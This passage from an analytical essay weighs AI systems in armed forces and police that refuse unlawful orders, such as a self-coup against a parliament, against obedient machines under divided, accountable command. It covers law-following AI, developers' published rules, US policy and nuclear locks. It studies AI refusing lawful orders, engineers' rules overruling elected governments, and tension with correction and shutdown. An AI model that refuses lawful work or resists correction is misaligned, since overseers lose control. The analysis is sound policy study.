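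O'Keefe and colleagues have not settled which laws should bind the agent. They prioritize the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the rules on compensating people for harm). They think obeying every law could be too burdensome, so an agent that must never commit murder might still be allowed to jaywalk.

An AI system would need to be bound by constitutional law to reliably refuse the hypothetical order. A system bound only by the laws on killing and injury might not refuse to empty the chamber if no one would be hurt. Nohle found that human soldiers can seldom invoke rules about who may decide on the use of force, but designers could build such rules into a machine from the start.

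O'Keefe and colleagues argue for binding AI systems to law rather than to a broader sense of right and wrong because law has a better claim to legitimacy in a democracy. When developers choose a model's values, they choose them for everyone, and people object when the results look partisan or foolish, as they did in 2024 when Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. A government could reasonably complain if a company's moral views stopped its police from acting, but it would have much less to complain about if its own constitution stopped them. The drawback is that a law-following system will carry out a cruel but legal order that a human officer might hesitate to follow.

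### Why government comes first

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure whether private users should be required to use law-following AI agents. They are much more confident that governments should be, partly because the existing checks on officials rely on fear of personal consequences, which AI agents don't face.

They illustrate the gap with a prison example. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages for the warden. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute. The medical staff acted in good faith on a forged note, and the state itself may be immune, so the prisoner may have nobody to sue.

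Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that automation would remove the people who might refuse to help a dictator. They conclude that the government should have to show that an AI agent reliably follows the law before deploying it in a sensitive post. Hiring rules offer a precedent, since some criminal convictions keep people out of the FBI and the armed forces.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments should ban AI agents altogether and rely on human personnel, though they take no firm position on when a ban would be right. A general ban would deprive citizens of better services. Officials may also need trusted AI to supervise AI that is too capable for people to check unaided. And if foreign rivals automate anyway, a government that had banned AI agents might later feel forced to adopt them in a hurry. This last point matters most for armies, and it is consistent with Forethought's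 warning that haste is how badly designed systems get into service.

A machine that was good at refusing unlawful orders would have advantages over a soldier. Under the American rules on such orders, a soldier who is unsure is personally safer if he obeys. A machine has no pension to lose, no prison sentence to face, no comrades to let down and no party loyalty to the prime minister. Engineers can also test it in thousands of simulated crises before it is used in a real one, which no army could do with a captain. But copies of one system share its mistakes, so five hundred of them may all misread a doubtful order at once, whereas five hundred soldiers will interpret it in many different ways.

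### When the law is unclear

A law-following system needs a way to decide what the law requires, and people disagree about that most during a domestic crisis. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two methods but don't claim that either works.

The system could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach conclusions that no ordinary lawyer shares. A government whose machines act on eccentric legal theories would be unstable. The system could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties it to an institution people already accept as the judge of such questions. But some rules that bind a government will probably never reach a court. The prediction must also exclude improper influences, or the system might count an action as lawful because it predicts that its principal will bribe the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American federal judges already make this kind of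 prediction when they have to guess how a state's highest court would apply state law.

Davidson suggested a similar test, based on how the judges of the Supreme Court would decide if they were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition was needed because, without it, the AI systems would follow a court that joined the coup.

The invented order would fairly clearly fail the court test, because it would stop parliament from voting. The test would often be much weaker under the American Insurrection Act, because courts mostly leave the president to decide whether an emergency exists. Law-following AI can be no stricter than the law, so a system that accurately predicted court rulings might deploy to an American city on a flimsy pretext without breaking its rules. It could still refuse particular unlawful acts once it was there.

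Another difficulty is who decides what the law means within the government. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute could require the executive branch's AI systems to refuse such an interpretation, but leave the answer to later research. The question is crucial to the case for refusal, because if the systems must accept whatever the government's lawyers say, a leader planning a self-coup needs only one lawyer willing to call the orders lawful.

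Handing the question to the courts also concentrates power. A single district judge, even an honest one with unusual views, could change how every law-following agent in the country behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

They also doubt that a system should refuse every action that might turn out to be illegal, since people don't, and legal systems sometimes develop because somebody breaks a rule. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, went further, arguing that the United States exists because colonies broke away illegally, and that machines that always enforced the law might have prevented it. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule could lock in too much. But he added that once a state has automated its army, the machines will do something when a province tries to secede, and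 their designers will have decided what, deliberately or by neglect.

### Machines that hold their fire

The idea of a machine that declines an order is older than today's AI. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes attacks, and blocks any attack that violates constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

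Arkin's approach requires engineers to translate the law into conditions a computer can check. Ashley Deeks, a law professor whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, expected this to be hard, because programmers would have to encode every applicable rule in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have changed this, because current models can read a statute in ordinary language and reason about it "with some reliability", and future agents could look up new rulings or ask a lawyer.

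In a 2021 article subtitled *Should Robots Refuse?*, Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard asked whether a robot should be able to refuse a human commander's manifestly unlawful order. Their test case was the duty to take precautions to spare civilians. They compared such a refusal to the system that takes over from a pilot when an aircraft is about to stall, which people regard as a safety feature and not as disobedience. The comparison is appealing, but it makes refusal look less confrontational than it can be. A pilot wants to stay in the air, so the system serves the pilot's own aim, whereas a prime minister who orders an attack on parliament intends the result that a refusal would prevent.

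These machines only hold their fire. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, did more when he came upon US soldiers killing Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. He landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians, told his crew to shoot if the soldiers attacked the civilians, had them flown out and reported the killing to his superiors. A drone modelled on Thompson would protect people from its own side. He was right, and many people would want such a drone above the square, but if it copied him in full it would sometimes misread the scene and threaten lawful forces. Dehn's legal test for human officials allows only measures that delay an unconstitutional order, and a machine should have no more freedom than that. Thompson's report to his superiors would be easier to copy than his armed intervention.

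### Three ways to refuse

Suppose robots under police command have replaced the battalion in the invented republic, and three designers have each built a version. The first designer's robots refuse an unlawful order and do nothing else. The second designer's robots refuse and send a report to a court or to the speaker of parliament. The third designer's robots pause when they receive a listed type of order, such as one to use force inside a legislature, and wait for a second authority, also the speaker, to confirm it.

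The comparison also needs an order that is lawful but looks suspicious. In this second case, police find a bomb under the chamber on the same night. The same prime minister, who has just lost an election and wants to stay in power, orders the robots to clear the room within ten minutes. Any well-designed system would treat that order as possibly unlawful.

| Design | Order to clear the chamber and stop the vote | Order to clear the chamber because of the bomb | How it fails |
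|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and do nothing | The robots stay where they are | The robots may stay where they are, so people have to carry out the evacuation | A small loyal force acts while every other machine stands still |
| Refuse and report | The robots stay where they are, and the speaker can raise the alarm | As above, and the speaker may receive a false warning of a coup | The prime minister cuts communications, or the recipient is on her side |
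| Pause for confirmation | The speaker says no | The speaker says yes, and the evacuation starts a little late | Nobody can reach the second authority, or the prime minister controls it |

The simplest design is for machines to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, which also gives them the least power over politics. But as Davidson pointed out in passing, if a tenth of the forces are loyal to a plotter and the rest are set to stay inactive, the tenth is enough to take power, and no machine will act to reverse the takeover. A colonel who refuses to defend parliament because he takes no side does the same harm. Shutting down in any confusing situation would help whoever acts first. Machines should therefore refuse specific unlawful orders and keep obeying lawful ones, including an order from the speaker to guard the doors.

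Refusal is more useful if the AI system also reports it to parliament, because a coup depends on appearing to have support. According to Davidson, the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that a military coup succeeds when members of the military come to believe that everyone else already supports it. A prompt, credible report that the robots at parliament have refused would weaken that belief. But designers need to take great care over what triggers a report and who can read it. On the night of the bomb, a mistaken warning could persuade members of parliament to barricade themselves in a room that is about to explode.

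Pausing for confirmation requires the least legal understanding from the AI system. The system only has to check whether an order is on a list, which can be short and public, and a person with authority and local knowledge then decides whether the order is lawful. Forethought's rules for military AI include a similar proposal, in which several senior officials approve an order and judges might be able to veto it. That proposal is equally part of the case for divided command. It is hard to decide what the system should do when nobody answers. If the speaker of parliament has to confirm an order but the robots may proceed without an answer, the prime minister could avoid the check by jamming the speaker's telephone. But if the robots have to wait for an answer, an armed gang could stop them from acting by kidnapping the speaker.

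A minute's delay is usually tolerable when clearing a building, so pausing looks like the best of the three options there, with a report to parliament whenever the confirmation fails to come. But a machine that is unsure whether it can lawfully shoot a person should not fire, because the shot can usually be taken later and can't be undone. The machine will sometimes hold back when firing would have saved a life.

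Where designers put the refusal matters as much as its form. The drone above the square has only footage of people throwing stones and an order to hold them back, and nothing in that information makes the order unlawful. The planning software has data on which units are going and which streets they will take, including that their routes end at parliament on the eve of a vote. Forethought makes a related point about chatbots, that some misuse may become apparent only over many sessions, and recommends that developers keep logs and review them along with information about each user's role. In the republic, the planning software would be the better place for a check, though staff officers could still draw up the plan by hand if it refused.

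### What developers' own rules cover

Some companies already publish rules of this sort for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It tells Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself requests them. Belshaw notes in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* that Anthropic compares this refusal to that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful demonstrators, and he thinks the company is asking Claude to be a conscientious objector.

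Anthropic also gives Claude a strong rule in favour of human control. Claude should not undermine appropriately authorised people who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop, even if it is confident they are wrong. Anthropic says this is not "blind obedience". So Claude may decline to help with a power grab but should not fight anyone who switches it off. This is closest to the design that refuses and does nothing else.

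Claude's constitution differs from law-following AI in relying mainly on judgement and values. "Illegitimate" is broader than "illegal", and could cover a leader who uses valid statutes to dismantle her opposition. But the broader word also leaves more to Anthropic's opinion of what is legitimate, which is the weakness O'Keefe and colleagues see in value-based rules. Anthropic also warns that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

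Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that the company also told TIME that models deployed to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The article calls this an extraordinary admission, because the rule against illegitimate power may be missing where it matters most. Anthropic's wording leaves open the possibility that a military model has the same rule or a similar one. But a parliament could not learn from the constitution how the army's model would respond to an order to act against parliament.

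OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public framework for how its models should behave, opens with red lines that the company says it upholds "across all deployments of our models". These prohibit any use of the models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity, war crimes or terrorism. An order to drag elected members from their seats could fall under the red lines if it involved violence or persecution, but an order to close parliament without bloodshed would be harder to fit under them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also objects to AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", but that passage is mainly about who gets to use and shape AI rather than who governs a country.

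For government customers, OpenAI relies on further promises. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) discussed its "commercial model behavior standards" separately from the three red lines that guide its work with the US government. OpenAI says its contract with the Department of War includes these red lines as restrictions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. In its principles for national security and law enforcement work, OpenAI also commits to uses of AI that "strengthen democratic governance and avoid concentration of power".

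Under the invented order, the three restrictions would rule out the armed drones in their autonomous mode, and perhaps the surveillance of the crowd. They would probably allow planning software that recommends units and routes, if an officer makes the decision. The principle about concentration of power would cover the whole operation, but it is a statement of what the company will support, and someone at the company would have to notice the operation and act. A contract binds the customer and gives the supplier grounds to object, but it does not by itself make the software refuse. The Intercept (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its Pentagon contract would respect its limits on domestic spying and lethal force, and told readers not to expect any proof.

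## The case for obedient machines under accountable, divided command

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's contract terms both let a private company shape what a government's forces can do, and supporters of obedient machines object to that. They think a machine should be as obedient to its lawful commander as a truck or a rifle, and that commanders, courts and legislatures should decide what is legal. The careful version of this view adds that command should be divided so that nobody controls enough obedient machines to seize power. American policy now includes much of the obedience they call for, but only small parts of the divided command.

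### The American policy

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It covers the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its addressees include the heads of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, so it could matter in a domestic crisis. It does not govern city or state police.

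Any AI system these agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must operate within the law. Steerability means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it. Controllability means that they can monitor the system and its results, and correct it when necessary. Neither definition specifies who sets the objectives or makes the corrections. A system that engineers had steered to respect the constitution would count as steerable, and so would one they had steered to obey the president alone. So the memorandum doesn't rule out a machine that refuses unlawful orders, provided the government chose that behaviour.

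It leaves suppliers much less room to choose it. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is understandable, since soldiers in the middle of an operation can't have a supplier switch off their software. The rule also followed a dispute with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* recounts that the company would not let the government use its models to spy on the population at home or to run weapons without human control.

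It is unclear whether the words about knowledge and approval apply only to changing a system or also to disabling it. If they apply to both, the government could knowingly buy a model with limits built in, but if they apply only to changes, it could not accept a supplier's off switch even if it wanted one. A refusal that engineers train into a model before delivery is hard to classify on either reading, because the supplier does nothing at the moment the model refuses. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal analysis, takes the order to mean that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is slightly narrower, since it targets companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy and lets agencies grant waivers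 of up to a year.

The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Under that definition, a drone in the invented republic would be a tool of the chain of command, not a member of it, because it is not an individual. A colonel who appointed himself commander would not be properly designated. A prime minister who set out to stop a vote would arguably have no lawful objective, so she would not be using the chain of command, whatever her rank.

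But somebody has to decide whether an objective is lawful, and the memorandum does not name that person. The definition also covers ends more clearly than means. The prime minister would describe her objective as restoring order, which is lawful. Her order is illegal because she would do it by clearing the chamber.

The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies answerable, "at every level of command", for whether their use of AI respects civil liberties and the Constitution, and it bars them from using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents clear accountability as one of the memorandum's main aims. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, writes that the memorandum merely "pays lip service" to these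 rights. The last section gives this harsh judgment some support, because under it the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officers, so a citizen harmed by a breach would have to rely on other law.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Trump also gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon issued the new version, so its contents, if it exists, are unknown. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it doesn't always announce such changes. In April it approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the changes became public in June, when Bloomberg News reviewed the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

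The last publicly known version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January and replaced one from 2012. It places its legal duties on people. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Those are mostly rules for fighting an enemy, so a commander who sent the same machines to a protest would have to look elsewhere for the law on using force against citizens.

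The standard in the Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The policy does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. Before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an American colonel who had made that mistake in public.

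The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to supply one in its June draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate data while it ran and record how it selected targets. Commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft would also write the directive's existing review process into law, making it harder for a defence secretary to drop. These provisions were not yet law when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* appeared, as the House and Senate were still negotiating the bill.

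The revised targeting doctrine shows why that detail matters. It describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now, and it raises the possibility that the speed of war will require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The doctrine does not contradict this, because the relevant chapter is about the future.

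Obedience gives people less control, though, when a machine acts more on its own initiative. If the prime minister tells a drone to hover above a particular door, an obedient drone does so and she is responsible. If she tells it to keep parliament secure, the drone has to work out who threatens parliament, and several very different actions would count as obeying her. Supporters of obedient machines therefore need orders to be narrow, because a vague order leaves software to make the judgments they wanted people to make.

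### Who writes the machine's rules

The main argument for obedience is democratic. A machine that refuses some orders has to apply a rule, and whoever wrote the rule has a veto over the government.

Suppose the republic's crisis ends well and the new prime minister takes office. A week later, armed supporters of her predecessor seize the state television station, and she orders police drones to help retake it. The drones stay on the ground because engineers at the company that made them, worried about dictators silencing the press, trained them never to use force against a broadcaster. The engineers meant well and may not know what is happening, but for that night they have overruled an elected government that was acting lawfully. Voters who could remove the prime minister for a bad decision have no way to remove the engineers.

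A soldier's refusal to follow an order is easier to accept than a refusal rule that engineers have built into a machine. The soldier is present and can hear new facts. He decides only for himself, so another soldier may disagree, and a court can later rule that he was wrong and punish him. The engineers' rule applies to every copy of the machine at once, and nobody can argue with it during the crisis.

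Obedience also keeps responsibility clear. If machines screen orders for legality, a commander may start treating their approval as permission. He can tell a court that the system would have stopped him had the order been unlawful, and the company can reply that it promised only a backstop. A commander whose machines simply obey can't make that excuse. This is a real drawback of machines that refuse orders, though how much it matters depends on whether courts actually hold commanders to account.

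An enemy could also exploit machines built to refuse illegal orders. A group that wanted to disarm a lawful government would only have to make lawful orders look illegal to the government's machines, for example by showing them children in front of a building full of gunmen, or a forged court order. Obedient machines are vulnerable to forged commands, but engineers understand how to authenticate a command much better than how to authenticate a whole situation.

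O'Keefe and colleagues can answer part of this, because their law-following AI would take its rules from the country's legislature rather than from a company's values. A prime minister never had the authority to order the chamber cleared, so she loses no legitimate power when a machine refuses that order.

That answer meets the objection for plain violations but not for doubtful ones. Statutes need interpretation, so somebody has to choose the training examples and tests that teach a machine what "insurrection" means, and that person has a veto over the orders whose legality lawyers would dispute.

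But someone must also write the list of commanders an obedient machine accepts, decide when to remove an outgoing leader from it, and choose what the machine does when two people on the list give opposite orders. In a disputed election, the official who maintains that list could decide who governs. Obedience therefore moves the hidden veto from the text of the rules to the list of names, which a court or parliament can at least inspect more easily.

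### Refusal and human control

Letting machines refuse orders also seems to conflict with the widely shared aim of keeping them under human control. People who fear that advanced AI might act against human wishes want it to accept correction. A machine with a right to refuse has grounds to resist correction, and its confidence in those grounds will be just as high when it is mistaken.

Separating orders to start from orders to stop removes part of this conflict. A machine can decline to begin an attack and still accept every order to halt, land or switch off, much as Claude is meant to under Anthropic's constitution. Such a machine fits the White House definition of controllability, which concerns monitoring and correction, as long as "corrective action" means restraining the machine.

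Deciding who can retrain the drones is the hard problem. If the prime minister's technicians can remove the drones' ability to refuse orders, that ability protects nobody from her, but if no human can change it, the republic is stuck with any mistake its designers made. Neither advocates of refusal nor advocates of obedience can solve this by choosing a better rule. The sensible solution is to let humans change the machine's rules only with the consent of someone the prime minister does not control, such as a parliamentary committee or a court. Advocates of refusal who accept this solution are relying on divided control too.

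### When the head of the chain breaks the law

Putting obedient machines under a single chain of command protects well against a colonel who refuses to return to barracks, but not against a prime minister who misuses them. The colonel loses control of the drones when his successor gets the codes, whereas every machine obeys an order that carries the prime minister's valid signature.

The White House memorandum says public trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to those who carry out the mission. That describes ordinary times well, but in a self-coup the leader at the top uses those lower in the chain to break its link to the democratic process, and the soldiers and machines below cannot detect this from the orders alone.

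Accountability afterwards is a weak remedy, because a prime minister who closes parliament will soon control the prosecutors.

### Dividing control

Supporters of divided control combine several measures, each against a different kind of plotter.

Buying from several suppliers limits what one company could do with a hidden loyalty. If its robots make up a fifth of the force, it can take control of at most a fifth. The White House memorandum criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to bring in advanced models from several. But the memorandum's purpose is to keep AI available, and a government with several suppliers can also replace one that objects to an unlawful use. Three drone makers that license the same AI model, or take updates from the same server, give no more protection against a hidden loyalty than a single supplier would.

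Limiting the force that any one person can direct helps deter ambitious commanders from rebelling. McMahon and Slantchev's model of the loyal general can illustrate this, although their paper does not extend it to several generals. In the earlier illustration, a general with resources of 3 faced guards with 1 and rebelled when the outside threat was small. If his force is instead split into two commands of 1.5, and one commander rebels while the other helps the guards, the rebel's chance of winning is 1.5 out of 4, or 0.375. That is less than the 0.4 that loyalty is worth to him, so he never rebels.

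The result depends heavily on what the other commander does. If she stands aside, the rebel's chance against the guards rises to 0.6, and with a small threat he again prefers a coup (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, against a cost of 0.1). If she joins him, dividing command has achieved nothing. With obedient machines, she decides what her whole command does, so fewer people's reluctance could upset a deal between the two commanders.

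*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to put the American military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. Whether that breaches a sensible cap depends on whether the headquarters will only buy and prepare drones or also direct them in operations.

A cap on generals doesn't constrain a prime minister who commands all of them, so it has to apply to her as well. Two-person authorisation limits her by requiring somebody else's consent for anything above a small scale. Suppose three officials each have a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of one another. If she needs only one of them to release the machines, the chance that she is blocked is less than 1%, but if she needs all three, it rises to about 49%.

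A rule that requires all three officials also blocks some lawful orders, nearly 6% of them if each official is unreachable or mistaken 2% of the time. The calculation generously assumes that the officials act independently, when the same threat or the same party may sway all three. Even so, it shows that adding officials helps only when the leader needs all of them, and makes her task easier when any one of them will do.

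Outside oversight is meant to catch abuses of the other measures, so the overseers must not report to the person they oversee. The American memorandum is weak on this, because when an agency grants a waiver to a company that has broken the policy, the agency reports the waiver to two of the president's own assistants. A classified annex covers sensitive matters. The Senate committee would give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, but the Arms Control Association points out that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

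In some countries, command is already quite divided by accident. In a federal state, police forces answer to many governors and mayors, and a president who wants to use all the forces has to persuade or override each of these officials. Shared software could undo that division without any change in the law. If every force ran its drones on one national platform, whoever administered the platform could control all the drones.

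### One order from start to finish

Suppose the invented republic has built such a system for its police drones. The prime minister orders twenty of them to push the crowd back from parliament's doors with tear gas. The order might be lawful, since people are throwing stones. But a few newly elected members are still outside, and clearing the steps could keep them from the vote.

The official signs the order with a cryptographic key, and the control system checks the signature against a register of officeholders and their powers. A valid signature shows that someone used her key on this exact order and that nobody has altered it since. It cannot show that she was free from threats or that the order is legal. The main risk is that the keeper of the register could leave her key active after parliament has replaced her, or cancel her successor's. The republic therefore requires parliament's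 clerk and the supreme court's registrar to agree to any change, though either could block a lawful handover by refusing.

A lawyer must then certify the order, naming the statute that permits it and the facts that justify it. The prime minister could abuse this step by appointing a lawyer who signs anything, or by giving an honest one a false report of petrol bombs. The lawyer could block a lawful order by not answering, so after ten minutes the request passes to a duty judge. Certification will stop few determined leaders, but it forces someone to sign a legal claim, and people who expect to be questioned about it later may hesitate.

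Planners next turn the order into a permission whose limits the drones themselves enforce. It allows twenty drones to use only tear gas, on the steps and forty metres of the square, for ninety minutes. A planner could quietly do a lot of damage by drawing the area to include the members' entrance. The prime minister could also keep renewing the permission until dawn, so the republic treats each renewal as a new order that needs fresh consent. Someone could obstruct a lawful operation by jamming the satellite signals the drones use to determine their position.

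The drones still cannot take off until a second key-holder releases them. In this republic that is the speaker of parliament, who sees the order, the certificate and the map. She notices the members' entrance on the map and refuses to release the drones until the planners leave a corridor to it. This step is worth having because she is independent of the prime minister, who could simply dismiss a deputy who refused. But she could also abuse her position, for instance by withholding consent until the government drops a bill. The system also needs a substitute in case she is kidnapped. Naming five would make it hard to paralyse the government, but the prime minister could then easily find one who will agree.

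This resembles the design in which a machine pauses for confirmation, except that the drones don't screen for suspicious orders. Every order above the cap needs the second key, so a prime minister can't avoid the check by making an order look innocent, though she may try to split one large operation into many small ones that stay under the cap.

Once released, the drones follow orders, and either key-holder can stop them without the other's agreement. That is the right default for using tear gas on crowds, but if armed men were storming the building, a speaker who held a key and sympathised with them could ground the drones defending it.

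The system records each step in a tamper-evident log. Every entry carries a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry changes all the codes that follow. Anyone with an earlier copy can then detect the change, which is why the court and parliament receive copies as the entries are made. The log does not detect entries that were false when made, and it does not record an order given by telephone to a human pilot. The ministry could also block its use by classifying it.

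Someone also has to read the records. In a US Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials working on Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

Weeks later, a commission reviews the operation. It can compare the certificate with the video and recommend that prosecutors charge whoever invented the petrol bombs. The prime minister's allies could fill the commission with friends or block the review with a pardon. If she has already closed parliament, the commission will probably never meet. Only the steps before release can stop a self-coup while it is happening.

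A competent plotter would probably avoid most of this by using the emergency bypass. Any government would insist on having one, because the speaker or the lawyer may be dead or unreachable when an attack begins. The republic could limit the bypass to a few machines, to defensive positions and to about an hour, and have it alert parliament automatically. The prime minister began by declaring an emergency, and without limits like these, that declaration would be enough to switch off every other protection.

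### What nuclear locks show

American nuclear weapons provide a precedent for some of these steps. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons that the United States kept in Europe for NATO's use. These "permissive action links" prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A two-person rule also keeps any individual from being alone with a weapon or launching one alone.

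The locks show that armed forces can accept weapons their own crews cannot use until a code arrives from elsewhere. Commanders had worried that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon, and people now raise the same worry about locks on drones. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people in charge of the locks made them useless without removing them.

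The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because their locks guard against thieves, rogue officers and allied troops who act without permission, but not against an unlawful order from the president. The president alone can order a nuclear attack and needs no other politician's agreement. The officers who handle the order confirm that it is genuine, and the two-key rule stops either officer from acting alone but does not restrain the president. If a republic copied this system exactly, its chain of command would be very secure, but the system would not restrain the prime minister at its head. Protecting against a self-coup requires giving the second key to someone who is not the leader's subordinate.

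Nuclear weapons also stay locked almost all the time, whereas police might need drones several times a week. People who approve requests that often will start approving them without reading them. Keeping a nuclear weapon locked normally endangers no one, but if police drones stay locked, whichever side brought guns could take control of the square. Engineers also build a permissive action link deep into a nuclear weapon so that a thief cannot easily bypass it. The owner of a drone fleet, however, expects to update its software regularly, and an update could remove the lock.

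### Rival forces

Rulers have long divided their armed forces. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examined how Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected their regimes from their own armies. All three gave sensitive posts to people tied to the ruler by family, ethnicity or religion. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army, such as Iraq's Republican Guard and Saudi Arabia's National Guard, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. The parallel force had to be strong enough, and close enough to the capital, to defeat the few units that might move against the ruler, but not the whole army.

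Erica De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, tested the idea more broadly with data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers balanced the army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias. But rival forces did not reliably deter attempts, and creating a new one could provoke an attempt because the army resented losing money and status. In Ghana, for example, President Kwame Nkrumah built up his own guard regiment, and the officers who overthrew him in 1966 counted it among their grievances.

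This evidence gives some support to divided control as a protection against coups, but very little as a protection against self-coups. The rival forces in Quinlivan's cases had separate barracks and commanders, but they all answered to one ruler. That arrangement can even help a leader who wants to break the law, since she can choose whichever force is most willing. To protect a constitution, the forces also need to answer to different authorities, as when a governor controls one and a president another. De Bruin's results come from rulers trying to stay in office, and they may not apply to forces that the law divides between institutions.

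Dividing command also makes a force less effective in battle. Rulers who fear their officers tend to restrict joint training, keep units from communicating and promote officers for loyalty over ability. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that such practices explain much of Iraq's poor performance in its war with Iran, and that Iraqi units fought better late in the war after Saddam Hussein relaxed them. In the two-command calculation, the general's whole force could beat a threat of size 12 in 20% of cases, but one command alone could beat it in only 11%. Obedient machines might reduce this loss, because a legislature could let separately owned drones share data and train together while keeping their release keys separate, though nobody has tried this on a large scale.

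The worst danger of balancing forces against each other is civil war. De Bruin finds that this can turn a coup attempt into prolonged fighting, because a side that might otherwise have given in quickly has the means and the motive to resist. In Sudan, for example, President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as a counterweight to the army. The two forces removed him together in 2019 and went to war with each other in April 2023.

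Machines could make fighting between rival commands more likely. Soldiers on opposite sides of a coup often know each other and look for reasons not to shoot, which gives their commanders time to bargain. Obedient drones would attack the other side's drones as soon as a commander ordered it, and a commander who risks only equipment may give that order sooner. A country that divides its machines between rival commands would therefore have a strong reason to lock the heaviest weapons with a key that neither commander holds.

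## When soldiers and police refuse orders

Soldiers and police can stop an unlawful order only if enough of them refuse it. Researchers have counted how armies behaved in past crises, and the results are too mixed to call refusal reliable. Most of this evidence concerns defection, meaning refusal by whole units or services, because individual refusals, such as a private quietly aiming over the crowd's heads, leave no record.

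### How often armies refuse

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) has the most useful count. Of 79 peaceful campaigns against authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2014, 40 reached what the paper calls the "dictator's endgame", in which a mostly peaceful movement demands that a dictator go, his police cannot contain it, and he turns to the army. The table adds up the outcomes in the paper's list of cases.

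| The army's first response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale force against the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Declined to use such force, or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (of 5 with a known outcome) |

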